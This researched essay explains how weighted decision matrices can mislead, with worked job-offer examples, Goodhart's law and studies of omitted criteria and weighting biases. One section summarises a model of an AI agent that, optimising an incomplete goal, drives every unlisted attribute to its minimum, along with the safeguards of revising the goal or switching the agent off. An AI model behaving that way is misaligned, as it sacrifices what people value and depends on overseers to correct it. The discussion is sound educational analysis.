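# Weighted decision matrices: how a personal scoring system can mislead, and how to use one well

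## What a decision matrix computes and how measures fail as targets

A weighted decision matrix is a table for choosing between options when more than one thing matters. Each row is an option, and each column is a criterion, such as pay or commute. The user scores every option on every criterion and gives each criterion a weight, a number that sets how much it counts. They then multiply each score by its criterion's weight, add up the results for each option, and see which total is highest. People in career advice and charity research usually call this a weighted factor model. *Weighted factor models*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, lists picking a country for a charity's programme and picking a career as typical uses.

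### The formula and three job offers

For each option the calculation is

total = (weight of criterion 1 × score on criterion 1) + (weight of criterion 2 × score on criterion 2) + …

with one term for every criterion. When the weights sum to 1, the total is a weighted average and stays on the same scale as the scores. If scores run from 1 to 5, so do totals.

Suppose someone has offers from three employers and cares about pay, how interesting the work is, colleagues and the commute. They score each offer on each of these from 1 (bad) to 5 (excellent) and put most of the weight on pay.

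| | Pay | Interest of the work | Colleagues | Commute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight** | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| **Job A** | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.6 |
| **Job B** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 |
| **Job C** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.3 |

Job A's total is 2.0 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.4 = 3.6, and it wins by 0.1. Its two-point advantage on pay is worth 0.8, but Job B makes up exactly that much with a two-point advantage on interest, worth 0.6, and a one-point advantage on colleagues, worth 0.2. Job A's lead therefore comes entirely from one point on the commute, the criterion this person cares about least. Someone who saw only the totals would probably think that pay had decided it.

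### Who uses such tables, and what they hope to gain

Career services hand out simple decision matrices. The University of Victoria's *Compare Career Options* is a worksheet with five equally weighted categories, one of them "gut feeling". Students rate each career out of 20 in each category and compare totals out of 100. *How to make tough career decisions*, from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on careers with social impact, suggests writing down four to seven priorities, scoring a shortlist from one to ten on each, and adding up the scores. Effective Thesis' *Weighted Factor Models (WFM) for Careers* includes explicit weights of 40% for impact, 30% for personal fit, 20% for salary and 10% for network.

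Charities use the method on larger questions. *Thinking About Decisions as a Weighted Factor Model*, a 2024 post from AIM, which helps people found new charities, shows a matrix for choosing the country in which a charity should run its pilot. In the comments, a reader asked whether a cost-effectiveness analysis, which estimates how much good each option does for its cost, would be better. AIM's writer replied that a matrix is more useful when there are fewer than five hours to spend, because a cost-effectiveness analysis is more error-prone and its errors do more damage. With fifty hours, the writer thought, it is much less clear which method is better.

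Governments use a more elaborate form of decision matrix called multi-criteria decision analysis. The British guide *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, updated in May 2024, illustrates it with the choice of a flat to rent, where price and size are easy to measure but layout and décor are matters of judgement. Putting everything on a common scale is meant to make the trade-offs visible. The guide warns officials not to confuse the method with "simple scoring and weighting", which at that date did not comply with the Treasury's rules for appraising public spending. The main difference is that the approved method's weights must reflect how far the options differ on each criterion. Most personal matrices, including the one above, are of the simple kind.

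People mostly want a decision matrix to protect them from their own habits of thought. 80,000 Hours objects to lists of pros and cons because they make it easy to put too much weight on something unimportant, and a written weight at least makes that visible. Effective Thesis adds that a matrix can counter the pull of whichever opportunity came up most recently, and can show that a path with little initial appeal does well once all the factors are counted. These benefits are plausible, but Effective Thesis doesn't test them. The AIM post estimates that following its advice gives about a 66% chance of ending up with the best available option, against 20% for a more typical approach. But those figures are the writer's guesses, and they cover a whole procedure in which much of the work is thinking up different options, so they don't show how much the weighting and adding contribute.

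The advisers tell people not to treat the result as final. 80,000 Hours says to use the score as "mainly a means of probing your thinking", and Effective Thesis suggests checking whether the top option feels right. They say little about why a sum of a person's own stated priorities would need checking. Part of the explanation comes from monetary policy.

### Goodhart's law

In the early 1970s central banks wanted to control inflation but could not do so directly, so they looked for something easier to control that moved with it. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate, a particular measure of the money in the economy, that had so far had the steadiest relationship with national income and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. The economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, describes this in his encyclopedia entry *Goodhart's law*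 (2018). He grants that an oil shock and a property boom and bust would have disturbed the figures anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had chosen as targets.

At a conference in Sydney that year, he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He says he meant it as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on only limited observations, but it caught on.

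Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives a more everyday example. Sales of wedding rings in April predict weddings in June and, less reliably, births a year or so later. A government that wanted fewer births might notice this and restrict the sale of rings. People would then marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and ring sales would no longer predict either weddings or births. The original relationship was real, but it depended on people buying rings for their usual reasons, and the policy would remove that condition.

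Most people now know the law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." a wording from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’*, on the auditing of British universities. One of her examples was the upper-second-class degree. The more everyone expects students to get one, the less anybody can learn from it about a particular student. Her sentence is easier to remember than Goodhart's and also stronger. He wrote that a relationship between two quantities "will tend to" collapse, while hers doesn't allow for a measure that gets somewhat worse but is still worth using.

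*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes a decision-maker who has a goal, G, but does not know enough to act on it directly and so relies on a measurable proxy, M. The decision-maker accepts only situations in which M reaches some threshold. A Goodhart effect occurs when this kind of optimisation makes the statistical relationship between M and G collapse. In the job example, G is true value, meaning how good a job would be for this person by their own considered standards, and M is the total. Taking the highest total amounts to raising the threshold until only one offer clears it. In the simplest version of the model, where M is G plus random error, the situations above the threshold still have a higher G on average than the rest. The person therefore does better on average by using the total than by picking at random, but by less than the totals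 suggest.

### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways the relationship between a measure and its goal can fail. They note that their categories don't match what Goodhart discussed. He wrote about central banks trying to steer an economy, while two of the four mechanisms require only that someone choose from a list.

**Regressional.** Selecting on any imperfect proxy also selects for the proxy's errors, so the option that looks best is usually not as good as it looks. If the person tried Job A's commute on an unusually quiet morning and the accurate score is 3, its lead over Job B was entirely error. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares this to drafting a basketball team on height alone. Taller players do tend to be better, but anyone who expects the tallest to be as good as the general trend implies will be disappointed. The paper equates this effect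 with the optimizer's curse in decision analysis.

**Extremal.** A proxy that tracks the goal over an ordinary range can stop tracking it at extreme values. Better pay has gone with a better life in every job this person has held, but a salary high enough to score a 5 may come from a firm that expects people to work most weekends. Manheim and Garrabrant separate two causes. The assumed relationship between proxy and goal may always have been too simple, with an error too small to notice in the ordinary range. Or the relationship itself may change past some point, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for.

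A **causal** failure happens when someone raises the proxy but the goal does not improve, because the two were correlated without the proxy causing the goal. For example, the person could rent a flat beside Job C's office, which would raise its commute score from 2 to 5 and its total to 3.6, level with Job A. But short commutes had gone with good evenings in the past only because the earlier jobs were near the person's friends, so a shorter commute would not by itself bring good evenings. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

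**Adversarial.** Another party with different aims exploits the measure. A recruiter for Job C who learns how heavily pay counts could move money from the pension to the salary. This would raise the pay score from 4 to 5 and the total to 3.7, enough to win, at no extra cost to the employer. Most people mean this kind of failure when they cite Goodhart's law. An example is the possibly legendary story that the British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began to breed cobras.

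How much these failures matter depends on optimisation pressure, meaning how hard someone searches for, selects or reshapes options to raise the total. Demski and Garrabrant suggest, as a rule of thumb, that regressional errors appear first as the pressure rises, followed roughly by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. Exceptions are easy to find. In the last example, the recruiter needed only one candid conversation, and the list still had only three offers on it. Still, the order seems a reasonable default for a small private choice. The subject also interests researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because such systems can optimise a proxy much harder than a person with a spreadsheet can. Developers now train some language models on scores from weighted checklists.

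### Why a person's own total is still a proxy

One could object that this doesn't apply to a private spreadsheet. A monetary aggregate is plainly a different thing from inflation, whereas a decision matrix consists of the person's own priorities in their own numbers. On this view, if they give pay a weight of 0.4, nobody else is in a position to say the weight is wrong.

The objection fails because people don't have an exact statement of their preferences in their heads, ready to copy out. Demski and Garrabrant, writing about the difficulty of giving an AI system a goal, start from the same premise: "We don't know what we want." They add that optimisation amplifies slight differences between what people say they want and what they really want. Both points apply to decision matrices. Few people could say whether how interesting the work is deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.35, and a person who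 wrote 0.3 did so largely because it is a round number that left the right amount for everything else.

The scores have a different weakness because they are forecasts, which can be sincere and still wrong. A 4 for colleagues at Job B may rest on one afternoon of interviews with people who were trying to make a good impression. Even with perfect weights and scores, the formula also assumes, without stating it, that the parts of a good job combine by addition, so that enough pay can make up for any amount of boredom.

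The UK Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) explains that the result indicates which decision would be consistent with the preferences people stated earlier. The result rarely captures everything that bears on the decision, so the guide describes the method as a tool for decision-makers and not a complete solution. Similarly, Job A's total of 3.6 follows from its four scores and the four weights. It is evidence about the job's true value only to the extent that those eight numbers are sound and adding the weighted scores is a sound way to combine them.

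### Two sources of error

A matrix can therefore lead someone to the wrong job in two ways. Some errors are in the table before anyone compares the totals. If the person had added a fifth criterion for "savings", which mostly repeats pay, Job A's total would be too high even if it were the only offer. The person can fix this kind of error by changing the table, in this case by dropping the savings column.

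Other errors appear only when the person picks the option with the highest total. If every score is an honest guess, as likely to be too high as too low, each total is right on average and there is no faulty cell to correct. Yet the winner's total is probably too high, because an option is more likely to win if it has been overestimated. Rechecking the table won't remove this error, and longer lists of options tend to make it worse. The remedy for a problem with a matrix therefore depends on whether the error is already in the table or arises from choosing the highest total.

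## Choosing the criteria: omissions and double counting

A poor choice of criteria can make a decision matrix wrong before the user enters any numbers. Leaving out something they care about in effect gives it a weight of zero, and listing one concern under two names gives it more weight than they intended. The user can't detect either mistake from the totals.

Omitting a criterion changes the winner only if it would have favored the losing option by more than the winning margin. Job A beat Job B by 0.1. Suppose the person forgot about free weekends, cares about them as much as the commute (a weight of 0.1), and would have scored Job B two points above Job A. Including weekends would have raised Job B's total by 0.2 relative to Job A's, so Job B should have won. Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 again would change both totals but not their order. A one-point difference would have produced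 a tie, and if the offers were equal on weekends, the omission would not have mattered.

### How much people leave out

*Generating Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2008) reports three experiments on whether people can list what matters to them in an important decision. An "objective" here is anything a person wants to achieve by the decision, which would be a criterion in a matrix. Business students first wrote down every objective they thought relevant, then ticked the ones that applied to them on a master list of about thirty. Finally, they matched the ticked items to their own list. A ticked item with no match was an objective the student agreed was relevant but had not thought of.

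| Decision | Students analysed | Objectives ticked (average) | Of these, on the student's own list | Of these, missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA programme, full-time students | 62 | 13.6 | 6.0 | 7.6 |
| MBA programme, executive students | 70 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 7.7 |
| Summer internship | 28 | 14.8 | 6.8 | 7.9 |

In every group, students had missed about half of the objectives they later called relevant. In the first experiment, 71% had missed at least one of the five objectives they ranked highest. They ranked the objectives straight after the matching, so some may have placed their own items near the top to make their lists look better. The second experiment put a week between the two steps so that students were less likely to remember which items were theirs. This time 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed the most important one.

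The students in the third experiment were choosing an internship at the time. They had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people, but they still missed more than half of their objectives. On a nine-point scale, they gave the objectives they had missed an average importance of 6.8, against 7.4 for those they had listed. An irrelevant item about mentoring other employees, included as an attention check, got 2.9.

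Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, which the disc-drive maker Seagate had formed from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked specifically about customers, shareholders and other groups, and let them correct the written record afterwards. The managers agreed that the combined list of 39 specific objectives represented what the company wanted, but the average executive had named 14 of them. This is weaker evidence about personal decisions, since an executive who runs one part of a company may reasonably leave the rest to colleagues.

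Ticking a box is easier than thinking of an objective, so some of the ticks may mean little. Bond and colleagues reply that students padding their answers would hardly have rated the extra items as very important. A bigger problem for anyone building a matrix is that the master lists overlap. The internship list has separate items for improving one's CV, becoming more attractive to employers, and working at a respected company, which are probably one concern for many students. Bond and colleagues also chose not to separate things people want for their own sake from things that only help them get something else. So a student who listed seven objectives and ticked fourteen may not need a matrix with fourteen columns. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that people with incomplete lists make worse decisions, but their results do make it likely that a first list is missing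 something its writer cares about a lot.

### What happens to the things left off the list

When you compare three job offers, a forgotten criterion makes the totals less accurate. It can do far more damage when a person or system can keep changing the options to raise the score. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this with a mathematical model. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but gives an AI agent a goal that mentions only some of them. Resources are limited, so not every attribute can increase at once. The agent keeps changing the world to score as high as possible on its goal.

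Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if this process settles at some final state, every unlisted attribute will be at its lowest possible level. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. It would then do better at its goal, so the state would not be final. This happens even if the agent isn't hostile to the unlisted attributes, because they use up resources without counting towards its goal.

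The person might still come out ahead if the gains on the listed attributes outweighed the losses, and a second theorem covers this possibility. Its main condition is, roughly, that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad for the person. This tends to hold when each further unit of an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources to produce, than the one before. Under that condition, for any level of value, however low, an agent that fully optimises the incomplete goal will leave the person below that level if an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. If the condition fails, there is some incomplete goal that an agent could pursue indefinitely while the person's value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

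Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the value of a state is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the system to maximise only ad revenue and engagement quality. Suppose none of the four can fall below zero, and the system starts with little revenue and engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being.

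| | Ad revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Sum of the two listed | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| **Best point** | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| **Later** | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| **End** | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the incomplete goal works well. Lowering well-being from 7 to 6 frees 13 units of the budget of 100 (49 minus 36), which is enough to raise ad revenue from 1 to about 3.7. Near the end, lowering well-being from 1 to 0 frees one unit, which raises ad revenue only from 7 to 7.07. The sum of the two listed attributes rises throughout, so anyone watching only that sum would miss the value peaking at 20 and then dropping below where it started.

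The final value depends on how far the unlisted attributes can fall. If diversity and well-being could not go below 2, the system would end at about (6.8, 6.8, 2, 2), where the value is 17.6. That is lower than at the best point but higher than at the start.

Most of this does not apply to a choice among three existing offers. Nobody is making Job A's colleagues worse in order to raise its salary, and the person choosing can't get a score above that of the highest-scoring offer. The offers may well be good on the criteria the person forgot. The model becomes relevant once somebody can move resources from unlisted features to listed ones, as the recruiter for Job C did by moving money from the pension to the salary.

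Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two safeguards. One is to stop the agent from changing anything that is off the list. Gains on the listed attributes are then real, but it is hard to protect things that nobody has named. The other is to let the person revise the goal at regular intervals or switch the agent off. If the agent might waste resources, the only safe move is to switch it off at once. If it lowers unlisted attributes only to raise listed ones, the person should list the J attributes on which a little more of the resources would currently add the most value. For small changes from that point, any progress on the goal is real. If the person repeats this often enough, relative to how fast the agent works, they keep gaining until the best J + 1 attributes are all equally worth improving. In the example, the designers should list ad revenue and engagement at the start and step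 in at (5, 5, 5, 5), when those stop being the right two.

Revising the list is useful even with only three offers. Diversity and well-being were not worth listing at the start because there was plenty of both. Similarly, someone who has always had free weekends probably won't think to list them, and will miss them only when an offer requires weekend work. So it makes sense to reread the criteria after learning the details of each offer and before adding up the scores.

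### Counting one concern twice

Adding columns to fix an omission can count the same reason twice, because a sum treats every column as a separate reason. Suppose the person adds the "savings" column, with a weight of 0.1, and gives each job the same score as it got for pay. After dividing by the new sum of weights, 1.1, Job A scores 3.73 and Job B scores 3.45. Job A's lead has grown from 0.1 to about 0.27, although the person has learned nothing new about either job and has only raised the weight on money from 0.40 to 0.45.

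Double counting is harder to notice when one criterion is a way of getting another. Decision analysts call something a person wants for its own sake a fundamental objective, and something that matters because it leads to something else a means objective. Bond and colleagues give the example of learning, which some people pursue only to earn a pay rise and others enjoy for its own sake. A ready-made list therefore can't settle whether a criterion is a means or an end for a particular person. If someone comparing job offers values learning only because it leads to higher pay later, a "learning" column beside "pay" counts money twice. If they also enjoy learning, the column should reflect only the enjoyment.

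*Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, a follow-up paper by Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), advises scoring options only on fundamental objectives, to avoid double counting. This is a good default, but it can be hard to follow, because the means to an objective is often easier to score than the objective itself. A person can time a commute but can only guess how good their evenings will be. They can score the commute as a proxy for the evenings without double counting, as long as the matrix doesn't have a column for both.

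Two criteria can rise and fall together without being duplicates. The better-paid jobs on someone's list may also be the more interesting ones, but if the person would want interesting work at any salary, both criteria belong in the table. A useful test is to hold one criterion fixed and ask whether a change in the other would still matter. With pay fixed, a job could score higher on savings only through something like cheaper rent nearby, and if that is what the person had in mind, the column should be named for it.

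### Splitting a criterion

A criterion can also gain weight when someone splits it into more detailed ones. Suppose the person decides that "interest of the work" is too vague and replaces it with "tasks" and "learning". They give each job the same score on both as it had on interest. Each new criterion is less important than interest was, so they give each a weight of 0.2 instead of 0.3. They leave the other weights alone and divide the totals by 1.1. Interest now has about 36% of the total weight, up from 30%.

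| | Pay | Tasks | Learning | Colleagues | Commute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Weight (before dividing)** | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | |
| **Job A** | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3.45 |
| **Job B** | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.55 |
| **Job C** | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.27 |

Job B now wins by 0.1. Neither 0.2 looks unreasonable, but together they give interest the same weight as pay.

People tend to give a concern more weight when it is split into several criteria, which decision analysts call the splitting bias. Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988), in *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, asked people to weight the criteria under three broad objectives. There were three to six criteria in all, depending on the version, so some objectives were described in more detail than others. People gave significantly more weight to the more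 detailed parts. This happened with several weighting techniques, though somewhat less when the researchers inferred the weights from judgements of whole options. The researchers suggested that a concern comes to mind more easily when someone has spelled it out.

*Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases* later proposed that people start with equal weights and don't adjust them enough. Say someone's considered weight for interest is 0.3, but they always move only halfway to it from the equal share. With four criteria, interest starts at 0.25 and ends at 0.275. If interest is split into two criteria, there are five at 0.2 each, so interest starts at a combined 0.4 and ends at 0.35.

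A third explanation is that people's numbers mostly reflect the order in which they rank criteria, as Pöyhönen (1998) found in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, a doctoral thesis from Helsinki. Someone who gives the most important criterion 100 tends to continue in nearly even steps, such as 90, 80 and 70. With the four criteria from the job example, that gives interest 90 points out of 340, or 26.5%. If interest is split into tasks and learning, the same habit could produce 100 for pay, 90 for tasks, 80 for learning, 70 for colleagues and 60 for the commute. Interest then has 170 points out of 400, or 42.5%. Weighting methods that use only the rank order have this problem even when the person is perfectly consistent.

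The size and direction of the error for any one person are less certain. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) objected that earlier studies had drawn conclusions about individuals from group averages. If one person weights two criteria 0.7 and 0.3 and another weights them 0.3 and 0.7, the average is 0.5 each, which is neither person's opinion. Pöyhönen and two colleagues then looked at individuals in an experiment, *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees* (2001). Dividing a criterion did shift the weights, but for some people and some sets of criteria the divided criterion lost weight. So a person can't correct for splitting by taking a fixed amount off every criterion they divide.

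Most of these experiments used students who had no stake in the result and got no chance to review their weights. Pöyhönen notes that reports of real decisions don't mention the bias, and suggests this is because nobody checks for it. She also found signs that people who understand the method better show less bias, though her groups were small and she calls the results very preliminary.

### Building the list

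Because people forget so much, it is better to start with a list that is too long and shorten it later. Bond and colleagues tested ways to help people write longer lists. They asked 295 business students to list their objectives for choosing an internship, and the average student listed 6.4. Students who were then asked only to look over the list and add anything missing added about half an objective on average. Those who first read that people usually list fewer than half of their significant objectives at the first attempt added 2.8. Students who read this warning and also had a target of at least three, six or nine more objectives added 3.1, 3.9 and 4.9 respectively. The students rated the additions about as important as the originals, at 7.2 against 7.3 on a nine-point scale. The researchers recommend trying to double the first list.

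First lists also tend to be narrow. When Bond and colleagues sorted the objectives students had listed in one of their earlier experiments into four categories, the average student had named 2.6 from the category they covered best and 0.6 from the one they covered worst. If students had drawn evenly on all four categories, the figures would have been about 1.8 and 1.4. Headings such as "short term" and "long term", or "personal" and "professional", may help a little. In the internship study, students who got both the warning and a set of categories added 3.6 objectives, which was not reliably more than students who got only the warning.

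Seeing examples first can lead people to overlook more of their own objectives. In another experiment, students who saw four sample objectives before writing their own list later recognised, on average, 10.8 objectives that they had missed, compared with 7.9 for students who saw none. The samples seem to have fixed their attention on similar objectives. This is a reason not to begin with a ready-made worksheet like the University of Victoria's. A worksheet can still help afterwards, as can a friend who knows the person well or someone who has faced the same choice.

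It is also better to write your own list before asking a chatbot for one, so that its list doesn't anchor you, and then to merge the two by hand, as Simon and Siebert advise in *ChatGPT vs. Experts* (2025). They took six organisational and policy decisions for which experienced analysts had published lists of objectives, and asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, for its own lists. They scored the results from 1 to 7 on nine properties. The median score was 6.25 for being understandable, but 2.75 for completeness and 3 for avoiding redundancy. For automated driving, the model's lists included minimising response time, which is a means to safety, and left out speed and comfort. Telling the model to exclude means objectives made little difference. Keeney reviewed the two lists for one of the decisions, on evacuating large buildings, and thought they were "better than most individuals could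 create", but not good enough for scoring options. GPT-4o mini is much weaker than the models available at the end of 2026, so a current one would probably do better.

Once the list is long, the person can imagine a job that scores 5 on every criterion and ask whether they would have any reason to turn it down. They might if the contract ended after six months, or if the firm was likely to close. Each such reason points to a missing criterion. The question won't catch every omission, since it relies on the same memory that produced the list, but it prompts the person to think about how a job could go wrong, which asking for "priorities" does not.

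The next step is to merge overlapping criteria. Bond and colleagues suggest that analysts ask clients "Why is this important?" about each objective. If the answer is another item on the list, the two probably belong together. For example, savings merges into pay, and "near a station" merges into the commute. They describe a decision with 30 objectives, many of them useful for thinking up alternatives, but only 5 used in the formal comparison. A criterion on which all the offers are about equal can also go, because no weight on it would change the order. Swing weights account for this because they depend on how much the options differ.

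The person should set the weights only after that, and should fix the weight of a broad criterion before dividing it. If interest gets 0.3, tasks and learning share that 0.3, perhaps as 0.15 each. With the same scores as before, Job A again totals 3.6 and Job B 3.5. Splitting can still change the result for a good reason, because scoring the parts separately can reveal something about a job that the single score hid. If the person looks more closely and finds that Job B deserves only a 3 for learning, its total falls to 3.35.

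Fixing the broad weight first doesn't remove every distortion. Earlier experiments suggested that a criterion also gains weight when it appears at the top level of the list instead of lower down, and weighting in stages tends to make the final weights more unequal. Pöyhönen recommends asking extra questions during the weighting, such as what happens if a criterion is divided. A person working alone can do this by weighting the short list, then weighting the divided list on another day and adding up the weights of the parts. If interest comes out at 0.3 the first time and 0.4 the second, neither figure is obviously right. With the other weights unchanged, Job B overtakes Job A once the weight on interest passes 0.35, so the choice between them depends on a difference this person can't judge reliably.

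## Scoring options on a coarse scale

After choosing the criteria, the person scores each offer on each one. Most worksheets ask for a whole number, often from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, and it is easy to write one down without deciding what it means. But a two-point advantage on pay adds the same 0.8 to a job's total wherever it falls on the scale, so the total makes sense only if going from 1 to 3 on pay is as good for this person as going from 3 to 5.

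### Order and distance

The psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales into four types by what you can learn from their numbers. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) applies these types to risk ratings.

| Scale | What the numbers show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Whether two things are of the same kind | Types of fruit |
| Ordinal | Which comes before which | Finishing places in a race |
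| Interval | Also how large the gaps are | Temperature in Celsius |
| Ratio | Also how many times larger one thing is | Weight |

Finishing places in a race are only ordinal, meaning they give the order but not the gaps. The winner may have finished a second ahead of the runner-up, and the runner-up a minute ahead of third place. On the Celsius scale, equal gaps are equal changes, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same change as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is arbitrary.

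A decision matrix needs interval scores. It doesn't need ratio scores, because adding 10 to every job's pay score would raise every total by the same amount and leave the order unchanged. Ordinal scores are not enough. Suppose two criteria have equal weight, the Oak job scores 5 and 1, and the Elm job scores 3 and 4. Elm wins by 7 to 6. If the labels 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 are replaced with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, a numbering that Krisper lists among those in use, the scores stay in the same order, but Oak wins by 17 (16 + 1) to 12 (4 + 8).

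The ranking of the three job offers is just as sensitive to the labels. With the labels 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, Job A beats Job B by 8.6 to 6.0. With 1, 5, 8, 10, 11, which keep the same order but bunch the top scores together, Job B wins by 9.0 to 8.5. Someone who meant only that a 5 is better than a 4 has no reason to prefer one set of labels to another, and so no reason to trust any of the rankings.

The scores need to capture strength of preference. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a thirsty person on a hot day who slightly prefers iced tea to iced coffee but strongly prefers either to no iced drink. The scores for tea and coffee should be close together, and both should be far above the score for no iced drink. Smith and Dyer (2021), in *On (Measurable) Multiattribute Value Functions*, state that any increasing transformation of the scores preserves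 the order of preferences, but only a linear one, which multiplies every score by the same positive number and perhaps adds a constant, also preserves their strength.

### What rounding does to the totals

Even if the steps are equal, scoring in whole numbers loses the values between them, which can put the worse option ahead. Suppose two jobs are compared on three equally weighted criteria. One job's true levels are 3.4, 3.4 and 3.4, which total 10.2. The other's are 2.6, 2.6 and 3.6, which total 8.8. After rounding, the better job scores 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 and the worse one scores 3 + 3 + 4 = 10.

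Rounding to the nearest whole point changes a score by at most 0.5. Because the weights sum to 1, it also changes a job's total by at most 0.5, which happens when it moves every score half a point in the same direction. If it also moves all of the other job's scores half a point in the opposite direction, the gap between the two totals changes by a full point.

Errors usually cancel to some extent, so the typical error is smaller. Suppose each true level is equally likely to lie anywhere within half a point of the written score, independently of the others. The rounding error on one score then has a standard deviation (a measure of its typical size) of 1/√12, or about 0.29. Multiplying a score by its weight multiplies the error by the same weight. Independent errors combine by adding their squares, and the gap between two jobs contains two errors for every criterion. So

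standard deviation of the gap = (1/√12) × √(2 × sum of the squared weights).

In the job example, the squared weights are 0.16, 0.09, 0.04 and 0.01, which sum to 0.30. The standard deviation is therefore 0.29 × √0.60, or about 0.22, while Job A's lead is only 0.1. On these assumptions, there is about a one-in-three chance that Job B would be ahead if the person had written down the exact levels. The one-to-ten scale that 80,000 Hours suggests would cut the standard deviation to about 0.10 in the units used here, because each step covers a smaller part of the range.

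Rounding errors don't average out to zero at the ends of the scale. If nothing can score above 5, a rounded 5 represents a level between 4.5 and 5, or 4.75 on average. Job A's 5 for pay would then be too high by 0.25 on average. Since pay has a weight of 0.4, this would add 0.1 to Job A's total, which is its entire lead.

### Turning dollars and minutes into scores

Scores for pay and the commute don't need rounding, because the person can look up the figures. Suppose Jobs A, B and C pay $90,000, $60,000 and $75,000. If $30,000 scores 1 and every further $15,000 adds a point, the pay scores are exactly 5, 3 and 4, as in the original table.

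But equal steps in dollars are probably not equally good. An extra $15,000 makes more difference to someone earning $30,000 than to someone earning $75,000. A value function accounts for this by turning a raw quantity into a score whose equal steps are equally good. Morton stresses that this differs from rescaling the raw figures, which is automatic arithmetic that doesn't take anyone's preferences into account.

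The usual way to build a value function is to find midpoints. The person first fixes the ends of the scale in advance, here $30,000 for a score of 1 and $90,000 for a score of 5. (Using the worst and best offers on the list instead would change what the weight on pay means.) They then look for the salary in between at which the raise from $30,000 is as good as the further raise to $90,000. Suppose they settle on $50,000. It gets a score of 3, halfway between 1 and 5. They then split each half the same way and get $39,000 for a score of 2 and $66,000 for a score of 4.

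| Salary | Score with equal dollar steps | Score from midpoints |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 1 | 1 |
| $39,000 | 1.6 | 2 |
| $50,000 | 2.3 | 3 |
| $66,000 | 3.4 | 4 |
| $90,000 | 5 | 5 |

Drawing straight lines between these points gives Job B a pay score of about 3.6 and Job C about 4.4, while Job A stays at 5. The totals become 3.6 for Job A, 3.75 for Job B and 3.45 for Job C, so Job B now wins even though nothing about the jobs has changed.

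The commute works the same way. Suppose the scale runs from 90 minutes (a score of 1) to 10 minutes (5), and the three commutes take 30, 50 and 70 minutes. The person might value cutting 90 minutes to 60, which gets them home in time for dinner, as much as cutting 60 to 10, so 60 minutes scores 3. They then give 74 minutes a 2 and 38 minutes a 4. Job B's commute score rises to about 3.5 and Job A's to about 4.3, which brings their totals to 3.80 and 3.63 respectively. The commute has so little weight that the shape of its curve hardly matters. A person short of time should start with the curves for the heavily weighted criteria.

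Not everyone accepts that people can compare improvements like this. An observer can see which drink someone picks but not how strongly they prefer it. Smith and Dyer quote the economist Mark Machina, who wrote that if someone asked him whether one improvement was larger than another, he would "respond to this question by asking what it meant." A good reply is to define the size of an improvement by what the person would give up for it. Then $50,000 is the midpoint if the person would give up as much interesting work to go from $30,000 to $50,000 as to go from $50,000 to $90,000.

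Smith and Dyer say that hardly anyone asks the question in this careful form, and they work through a case where the shortcut fails. Someone is choosing between lives that differ in health, on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and in length, up to 50 years. They value a life at its health multiplied by the square root of its length. If an analyst asks for the midpoint of health, they will naturally say 0.6. But with 50 years to live, they would give up 40 of them to improve their health from 0.2 to about 0.45, and also 40 to improve it from 0.45 to 1. Scores that will be added together therefore need a midpoint of 0.45, and using 0.6 can put lives in the wrong order. The shortcut fails because better health is worth more to this person the longer they live. So before using the shortcut to score pay, someone comparing jobs should ask whether an extra $10,000 would improve their life as much in a dull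 job as in an interesting one. If it would, and the same is true of the other criteria, the shortcut is safe.

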